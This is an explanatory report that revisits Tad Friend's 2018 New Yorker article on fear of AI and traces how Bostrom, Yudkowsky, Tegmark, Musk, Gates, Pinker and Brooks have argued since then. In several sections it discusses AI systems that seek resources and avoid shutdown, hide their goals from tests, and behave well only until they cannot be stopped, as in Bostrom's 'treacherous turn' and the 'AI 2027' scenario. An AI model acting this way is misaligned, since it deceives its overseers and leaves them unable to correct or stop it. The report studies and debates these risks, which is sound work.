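# Tad Friend's 2018 New Yorker article on fear of AI, and where the people in that debate stand now

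## What was the 2018 article, and what could AI do when it appeared?

*The New Yorker* published Tad Friend's article "How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?" in May 2018. Friend has been a staff writer at the magazine since 1998 and writes its "Letter from California". The question in his title was part of a public dispute, then about four years old, over whether machines might come to outthink people and whether people could keep control of them if they did. In June 2018, weeks after the article appeared, OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, released the first of its GPT language models, the line that later led to ChatGPT.

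Kumar (2018), in *FLI May, 2018 Newsletter*, listed the article among press coverage of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI and nuclear weapons, and quoted its subtitle, according to which thinking about AI "can help clarify what makes us human". The listing suggests that Friend mentioned the institute or someone connected with it, though Kumar does not name anyone Friend quoted. The article's text was not available for this report, so the comparison here starts from what people in the debate had published by May 2018 and does not assume that any of them was one of Friend's sources.

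AI drew attention elsewhere that month. On 15 May Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who founded the institute, debated the future of AI with the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng and the investor Jim Breyer at a Microsoft summit for chief executives. AI and Faith's *May 22, 2018 Curated Content* (2018) summarises a piece in *The Atlantic* in which Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, warned that AI would matter as much as the printing press and would probably be more destabilising. Google had just shown Duplex, a program that makes phone calls for its user in a voice so lifelike that it "freaked everyone right out", as a magazine columnist wrote in *I tried to teach an AI to write this article*.

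### The vocabulary

People in 2018 used narrow AI, meaning AI built for one kind of task, such as playing Go or recognising faces. A White House report of October 2016 found "remarkable progress" in narrow AI and gave translation, strategic games and self-driving vehicles as examples, according to Slator, a news service for the translation industry.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, but definitions vary, so two people can agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The White House report, in a passage that Robotics Law Journal (2016) reproduced, defined it as behaviour as advanced as a person's over the full range of cognitive tasks, and described a "broad chasm" between that and narrow AI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans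 at most economically valuable work". The charter was new when Friend's article appeared; The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered it on 10 April. OpenAI's definition is stricter in that the system has to do better than people, but looser in that it has to do so only at most paid work.

Superintelligence is a further stage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book popularized the term, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, described it as at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, given as a date or as probabilities over dates. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that ability rises faster and faster.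 Much of the fear in the debate rests on the argument that such a loop is likely.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. In an IBM lecture, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, already predicted an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to design a better one, and he left open whether it would end in utopia or in extermination. The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. With one step that Chalmers made explicit, it runs as follows:

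1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can. Since people designed this one, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is in the same position as the old one, and the process repeats.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers usually drop this condition from the end of Good's sentence. Good also expected an ultraintelligent machine to follow soon after human-level AI. He wrote that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical,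 but that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He didn't explain how he arrived at that figure.

Chalmers restated the reasoning as separate steps that a critic can dispute. In his version, there will be AI as intelligent as people, then AI more intelligent than any person, and then superintelligence, each "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, whether a disaster, a lack of desire to continue, or active prevention. Good's loop supports only the last step, from AI somewhat above the human level to superintelligence, so the arrival of human-level AI needs separate evidence.

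The loop could also be fast or slow. If each machine is only slightly better than its predecessor, a long series of small gains may not look like an explosion. Chalmers quotes some arithmetic from 1996 by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later withdrew his endorsement of it. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now work twice as fast, the one after takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each doubling instead requires twice as much research as the one before, the extra work cancels out the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is ordinary exponential growth.

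Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, builds his case on this point. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only the growth rates. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, he notes, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years. In most fields, good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, held only because companies put far more people and money into it. But those growing inputs did keep progress exponential for four decades, and AI that can do research would itself be a very large new input. Thorstad shows that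 Good's argument is incomplete without a premise about returns to research, but not that the premise is false.

Good later changed his mind about the outcome, but not the mechanism. He opened his 1965 paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

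### What AI could do in May 2018

Good had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". By 2018, neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections, were behind the advances that drew most attention. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, summarised these advances for a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 18 April in the *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018). In 2012 a neural network correctly named the objects in a standard set of images about 85% of the time. Five years later the figure was around 98%, better than people who had tried the same test. Related techniques could produce nearly realistic fake pictures, sound and video, and in 2017 people had begun using them to put celebrities' faces into pornographic films.

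Clark also acknowledged that the systems made mistakes that seemed "alien" to the people who built them, and that nobody could measure progress well. Companies kept the performance of their self-driving cars secret, and robotics had no standard tests, so anyone forecasting the future of AI that spring had patchy data.

AI performance in games was easy to score. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul, according to a book review in Communications of the ACM. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) extended that method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess)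 under the name AlphaZero.

AlphaZero starts with the rules and random play. A neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure uses both to explore promising lines, and so picks better moves than the network would alone. After each game, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred and its estimate towards the actual result. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. Silver and colleagues played matches of 100 games against the leading program in each game, with these results for AlphaZero:

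| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (after three days of training) | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, a figure that made headlines, but that training used about 5,000 specialised chips.

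Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Australia, had guessed in a book that getting AlphaGo to play even chess well would take significant human effort, and AlphaZero proved him wrong within about a year. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on AI in games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. That generality covered three board games with fixed rules and nothing hidden from either player, and Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each. By the definitions above, AlphaZero was still narrow AI. Its self-improvement was also limited to playing games, whereas Good's loop needs a machine that becomes better at designing machines.

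The most important advance for what came next was in translation. Earlier systems mostly read a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before, so engineers could not spread the work on a sentence over many processors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed that constraint with a design called the transformer. For every word, the network scores how relevant each of the other words is, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and builds a new representation of the word from the weighted mixture. It can do this for all the words in an input sentence at once. On BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, the transformer scored 28.4 from English to German, more than two points above the previous best, and 41.8 from English to French. Training took three and a half days on eight graphics processors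 and used about a sixth of the computation that Google's earlier system had needed for French.

Machines still read poorly when Friend's article came out. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues that introduced GPT, compares its results with the records that stood at the time. On reading questions from middle and high school English exams, the best earlier system, a combination of nine models, had answered 53.3% correctly. On choosing the right ending for a short story from two options, where guessing gives 50%, the best system had scored 77.6%.

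GPT raised the two scores to 59.0% and 86.5%. Radford and colleagues blamed the earlier limits on a shortage of labelled data, examples that people had marked with the right answer. They first trained a transformer to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in more than 7,000 unpublished books, which needed no labels, and then trained it briefly on each task. It set records on nine of twelve tasks and fell below an earlier system on one small test of logical inference. These were solid gains, but they would not have forced a sceptic to reconsider. OpenAI's next paper in the series, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, still described current systems as brittle and as "narrow experts".

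### When, how dangerous, and by what route

People who disagreed about AI in 2018 were often answering different questions: when AGI would come, whether it would be dangerous, and whether the methods of the day, neural networks trained on large amounts of data, could lead to it at all. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) had already distinguished an explosion thesis, an unfriendliness thesis and an inevitability thesis, each with its own arguments.

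Conflating the questions affected policy. The 2016 White House report put general AI decades away and advised that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", according to Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016). The advice follows from the date only if preparing for AGI takes much less time than remains, which is a separate claim. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his co-author made a related complaint against Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had answered Bostrom with a survey of experts. They argued that a quarrel over survey results distracted readers from Bostrom's core argument, which is about what a superintelligence would do.

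A person can also be right on one question and wrong on another. Good expected his machine by 2000. He was wrong about the date, but that is little evidence about whether his loop would work once such a machine existed. Judea Pearl, a pioneer of machine reasoning about probability, thought in May 2018 that the field was taking the wrong approach, because its systems learned associations and could not reason about cause and effect. According to AI and Faith's summary of his interview in *The Atlantic*, he was still confident that machines able to do so would exist and would be capable of evil.

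## What have those who warned of danger said since 2022?

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave one of the best-known warnings. In December 2014 he told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held people back. He was describing Good's loop and how it could end badly. Hawking died in March 2018, two months before Friend's article. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had mostly asked for attention, research and some regulation. They have kept speaking about AI, and they now disagree over whether anyone should build superintelligence at all.

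### Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2014 book made the most careful case for the warnings. It starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, and that skill does not determine the ends. His famous example is a superintelligence told to make as many paper clips as possible. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) describes how the machine might begin by playing the stock market and building factories, and finish by turning the whole observable universe into paper clips. This would be an extreme case of specification gaming, which means meeting the literal goal in a way the designers did not want.

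The main objection is that the thesis concerns what is possible, and engineers do not pick goals at random. A system that learns from human writing and approval may end up with goals close to ours. Some philosophers add that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise moral truths and act on them. The point about training does not refute the thesis, but it shifts the debate to the empirical question of how reliably training produces the goals developers intend.

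Bostrom's next premise, instrumental convergence, is that most goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. A machine built to make paper clips, for example, can't make them if it is switched off. The premise doesn't assume a lust for power, so the psychologist Steven Pinker's reply that such a drive comes from evolution and not from intelligence is not enough to answer it. A better objection is that the premise describes an agent that pursues a goal without limit and over a long time. A program that drafts a letter and then stops has little reason to gain resources or avoid shutdown. The premise therefore matters more if people give AI open-ended, long-running tasks, which companies have commercial reasons to do.

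The remaining premise is that nobody could correct a system that was far ahead of everyone else. Bostrom calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, quotes his definition of it as enough of a technological lead "to achieve complete world domination". In its restatement of the argument, the threat comes from a rapid rise in ability combined with unpredictable goals, so many critics dispute that the rise would be rapid. The critique argues that an agent can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting itself, because it also needs data. Thorstad's doubts about returns to research also give a reason to expect slow improvement. If many systems improve slowly side by side, people can correct the early ones, and no single machine pulls far ahead.

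Bostrom answered the hope of learning from early systems with an argument he called the treacherous turn. A weak machine with bad goals has a reason to behave well until people can no longer stop it, so good behaviour in early systems would be poor evidence of how later ones will behave.

### Bostrom on when to build it

Bostrom ended *Superintelligence* by calling the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority", at least from an impersonal point of view. His next book on the subject, *Deep Utopia* (2024), supposes that the transition to superintelligence has gone well and asks what people would live for once machines could do everything better. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he turns to the harm done by waiting, pointing out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise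 kill the patient, and rejects the more usual comparison to Russian roulette.

His simplest model sets launching superintelligence now against never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

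(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

That number is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same inequality would put the limit at 33%.

"Now or never" is also not the real choice, and Bostrom goes on to let safety research reduce the risk over time. Waiting then has a benefit, a safer launch, and a cost, the people who die in the meantime. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after it (1/1,400) and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk, the two balance when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). For a starting risk of 50%, his formula gives these results:

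| Reduction in risk per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The longest delays come when safety research moves at a middling speed, because fast research finishes soon and very slow research is not worth waiting for. Anyone who accepts this reasoning must also accept the top row, where safety research barely helps and the model's best option is to launch immediately, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone.

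Bostrom adds refinements, such as discounting future years and allowing for aversion to risk, both of which usually lengthen the wait. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the real system to study, so he favours a pause of months or a few years then. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before full deployment. He is wary of government-imposed pauses, which might push the work into military programmes or become permanent. He says that his models do not on their own support any particular policy.

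The model includes only people who are alive now. If future generations are included too, extinction is a vastly greater loss, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could then be worthwhile if they lowered the risk. In a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had meant to cover that perspective too, and that the follow-up "might never get done". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

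The version of the model with safety tests also doesn't account for the treacherous turn, the case that worried Bostrom in 2014, in which a system hides its goals. In that version, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, but a system that hid its goals would fail less often.

He still thinks superintelligence might kill everyone, but he now argues that, for the people alive today, even a large risk of that can be worth taking.

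### Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky has moved the other way. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. In a 2008 essay he wrote that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. At that time he treated the danger as a technical problem that his institute was trying to solve. In a March 2023 *Time* article, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

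Developers currently train AI systems by rewarding answers that people like and penalising others. This shapes a system's behaviour in the situations that training covers, but Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect that behaviour to carry over to situations in which the system is smarter than its trainers. He makes this argument in reply to the hope that AI will pick up human goals from human data.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. As Bostrom reads them, the ban would have no end date, yet they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a team of genetically engineered geniuses has helped the world prepare. Yudkowsky told *The New York Times*, as quoted by The Decoder, that some of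 Anthropic's employees were "noticeably better than the pack" but that the law should treat all the companies alike.

Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers a chain of thought experiments instead. This objection weakens the case for certainty more than the case for worry. If training cannot guarantee a system's goals, nobody knows what a superintelligence would want. The conclusion that everyone dies also requires nearly all unintended goals to be incompatible with human survival. MIRI (2026) was a little more cautious in May, writing that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Yudkowsky takes a stronger position than he did before 2018. His diagnosis is much the same, but he now asks for prohibition rather than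 research.

### Tegmark and the open letters

Tegmark's demands have also grown, though more gradually. In a 2015 open letter, his Future of Life Institute called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, he described a range of futures with superintelligence, several of them good.

The institute's letter of March 2023 went further, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. No leading developer paused its training. Tegmark and Musk signed the letter, but Yudkowsky did not, because he thought it asked for too little.

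Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this one, which called for treating the risk as a priority but did not call on them to stop anything. In October Tegmark made his case to the US Senate in a *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023).

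The institute's statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) reported that several Nobel laureates and celebrities had signed the statement. Unlike a six-month pause, the ban would have no set end date, and those who want to build superintelligence would have to show that its conditions had been met.

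Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement found less opposition. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark's figure seems to count everyone except the 5% who supported the current state of unregulated development, including people who may simply want some rules.

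Tegmark's position, too, is stronger than before 2018. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), he issued the *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026). In it he praised Anthropic and OpenAI for defending the principle that AI should never kill people without meaningful human control, and urged lawmakers to write such limits into law so that safety would not depend on a company's internal policy.

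### Musk

Musk has combined warning about AI with building it more conspicuously than anyone else in the debate. In October 2014 he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", a line still famous enough in 2026 to be a quote of the day (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*). In August 2017 he tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea", and a month later that national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war (Fortune, 2023).

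By then Musk had already helped to found an AI laboratory, OpenAI. He explained why in an interview of 1 December 2026, which the Chinese business site Huxiu translated in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). By his account, he said at his birthday party in the Napa Valley that humanity must survive alongside machine consciousness, and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist". Musk said that Google then had most of the leading researchers, computing power and money, so he decided to create OpenAI as a non-profit counterweight. This is Musk's own account, given after he lost a court battle with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's early days.

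Elon Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed the call for a pause, and launched it in July. He has given more than one reason for founding it. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) reports that he thought a smarter AI would be less likely to wipe out humanity. In an interview broadcast in October 2026, which the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji summarised in *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he said that AI should seek the truth and be curious, because a curious AI might prefer to see humanity continue and spread to other planets. The orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt this, since a curious machine might find people interesting but might also run experiments on them.

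Musk's other reason is that he can't stop the industry, so he would rather take part and try to influence its direction. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist's editor, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said that founding OpenAI had sped AI up, which "wasn't really my intention", and that he could either be sad about it or "join the club". But he also said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for all. That position goes well beyond resignation and is hard to reconcile with the letter he signed in 2023.

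Musk's estimate of the danger has changed less than his conclusions. In October 2024, while xAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $40 billion, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2024). When the Economist's editor asked in 2026 whether he stood by that figure, he replied that in the long run we are all dead. He also said that the risk was "not zero" and that he thought it unlikely people would still be in control in ten years. The Chinese news site Guancha reported in *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) that he repeated on 1 December that the chance of a superintelligence destroying all or nearly all of humanity is not zero.

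In August 2026 Musk told employees of Cursor, a company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that if loss of control is inevitable, it can't matter who builds it first. One possible answer is that the first builder might give the system values that last after control is lost, which fits what Musk says about curiosity. But this would require his company to instil values reliably, and Landymore recalls that its chatbot, Grok, has called itself an incarnation of Adolf Hitler.

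Musk still supports precautions. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* describes his proposal that leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, should have a week or two to inspect each other's new models before release and should report dangers to both governments. The article also notes that his decision to "look on the bright side" suits his business interests. That is a good reason to examine his reasons closely, though it does not make them false. He still warns of extinction, but now presents the danger as a reason to build AI.

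### Gates

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, always warned more mildly. In January 2015 he told Reddit users that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" and did not understand why some people were not, but he expected decades of useful, less intelligent machines before serious trouble began.

In March 2023, Bill Gates published "The Age of AI Has Begun", an essay mostly about health, education and productivity, in which he called AI as fundamental as the microprocessor and the internet. He wrote that a machine might one day decide that people were a threat or stop caring about them, but that this problem was no more urgent than it had been before the recent advances. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. "The Risks of AI Are Real but Manageable", published in July, deals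 with dangers that were already present or close, such as faked videos, cyberattacks and lost jobs, and argues that people have managed disruptive inventions before.

In his annual letter of January 2026, Gates named the use of AI by bad actors and the disruption of the job market as the two big challenges of the next decade. He was especially worried that a small group might use AI to design a biological weapon. He now puts less emphasis on the danger of superintelligence, though his view of it may not have changed, and worries mainly about what people will do with AI.

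## What have the sceptics of 2018 said since 2022?

The sceptics of 2018 thought the warnings overblown for different reasons. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that AI would be dangerous, the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that it would advance as fast as others promised, and the computer scientist Hector Levesque doubted that learning from large amounts of data could produce real intelligence.

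### Pinker on the danger

Pinker expressed his scepticism in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and explained it at length a year later in the essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal. The goal itself has to come from somewhere else, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Human brains combine reasoning with urges to dominate rivals and pile up resources because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. Machines designed by engineers have no such history. Pinker concludes that people who fear enslavement by AI mistake a quirk of one primate species for a property of intelligence.

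Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, but he reaches the opposite conclusion because of instrumental convergence. Power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI can have a reason to seek it without any desire for it, just as a doctor who doesn't care about money still needs some to open a clinic. Pinker's definition of intelligence strengthens this reply, because a system that is good at finding means to its goals is likely to identify power as one. His argument therefore answers only the fear of an AI that wants to dominate for its own sake.

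He does discuss AI that has no wish to dominate but does harm by following an instruction too literally, as in the paper-clip story. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to hand it the world untested, and an AI that can rewire brains but can't tell what its makers meant. He argues that working out a speaker's intention is part of intelligence. Today's language models support him on this point, as they usually grasp what a loosely worded request means. But a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else, as a con man does with his victims. Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something allows for this.

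He bases his trust in testing on history. Death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their twentieth-century peaks, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. This record is a good reason to expect people to fix the faults of ordinary AI products, but it is less reassuring about a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it, or about a system that, as Bostrom feared, behaves well only while it is weak.

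Pinker also objects to the idea of superintelligence. He sees intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each good for some problems, rather than a quantity that an AI could keep increasing. He argues that knowledge comes from observation and experiment, which take time however fast the computer is. In 2019 he added that the AI systems of the time were nowhere near general intelligence, and that each was an "idiot savant" that succeeded only at tasks requiring no abstract reasoning.

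That last assessment has held up poorly. In October, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Pinker's record in Alexander (2026), *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. When the two took part in an online debate about GPT-3 in 2022, the model could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to get such questions right and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By the time of Alexander's letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids.

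Alexander also answers the point about gadgets. The AI systems that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills. A shared cause, such as larger models and more data, could explain this even if intelligence isn't a single thing. But if the abilities improve together, that makes little difference to the argument.

All this shows that Pinker underestimated what AI would be able to do. He can no longer argue that the technology is too limited for the question of whether it would seek power or kill anyone to be pressing. His argument about motives is unaffected, because none of this shows that capable AI will do either.

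Steven Pinker has not changed his conclusion. In March 2023 he described discussions of AI as an existential threat as "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and "real AI", in a statement published in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that formal debates are a spectator sport, and stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". According to the letter's subtitle, "the dangers of AI are real" but "doomerism may be counterproductive".

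Two months later, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) challenged "AI 2027", an April 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligence pretends to share human goals until it can kill almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027, the forecasters' most likely year, was by then about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030. An uneventful 2027 would discredit the schedule without settling whether such an ending is possible. Four days after the essay, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) presented a podcast with Pinker. The first question was still whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

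### Brooks on the speed

Brooks has worked in AI since January 1976. He led a robotics group at MIT and co-founded iRobot, maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a 2014 remark in which he traced the worry about AI to a "fundamental error". He thought people saw real advances in one part of the field and overlooked how hard it would be to build "sentient volitional intelligence".

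On 1 January 2018 he turned his doubts into dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He predicted that each development would happen by a given year, no earlier than a given year, or not in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050. He promised to score himself every January until 2050, when he will be 95.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, his eighth review, judged that the predictions had "held up pretty well", though overall he had been "a little too optimistic". He finds this ironic, because many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. In the middle of the year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he ruled early on seven predictions with dates up to 2028. That left 19 open, five of them of the "not in my lifetime" kind. These are some of the predictions that bear on AI:

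| Prediction | Date he gave in 2018 | Situation by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, from 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo ran in five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| A robot that gives old people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
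| A talking agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repeated patterns | Laboratory: not before 2023; in use: 2025 | Fluent conversation but, in his view, no adequate memory |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo came close in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote human help |

The first three predictions were correct. The prediction of a next big thing is the most impressive, because Brooks also wrote that published papers on it would already exist, and the transformer paper had come out in June 2017. He admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. He also scored himself generously, because he had predicted something "beyond deep learning" and language models are deep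 learning. He himself describes them as the same sort of network with many more layers.

The prediction about the talking agent failed. "I was too optimistic," he says. The technology produced fluent language sooner than he had expected, but he thinks a model's record of the current conversation is no substitute for memories of past events.

Brooks is less strict about the taxi. By January 2025 Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had not expected before 2032. He classes this as "hemming and hawing", his category for achievements that look like the promised thing but rely on hidden human help. His view has some merit. During a power cut on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that waiting cars blocked junctions. The company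 also pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. This human help costs money, which limits how fast the service can spread.

But in mid-2026 Brooks relaxed his definition for the 50-city prediction, and now counts taxis with remote human helpers. By that definition, the 50-city prediction still looks safe, but his single-city prediction was roughly eight years too late. The single-city prediction is the clearest case on his list of something arriving sooner than he thought.

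Most of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date, so they count as correct even if it takes decades longer than he expected. A more informative test is to compare his dates with what others were promising at the time, and on self-driving cars he was much closer to the truth than industry executives. He keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about the cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and by his account none has come true.

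He is critical of language models but not dismissive. A model learns which word is likely to come next, he writes, so it produces "something that sounds like an answer to the question", which may or may not be accurate. The first time he used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed instructions for programming a new Apple chip with library functions that did not exist. He thinks more training does not necessarily help but "boxing things in" does, meaning surrounding a model with mechanisms that check and limit its output. He calls coding assistants a great example and says they have made real progress in a "high impact, but narrow use field". He predicts that companies will compete on this boxing-in until 2036, and that the dexterity of robots in everyday use will "remain pathetic" compared with that of human hands for at least as long.

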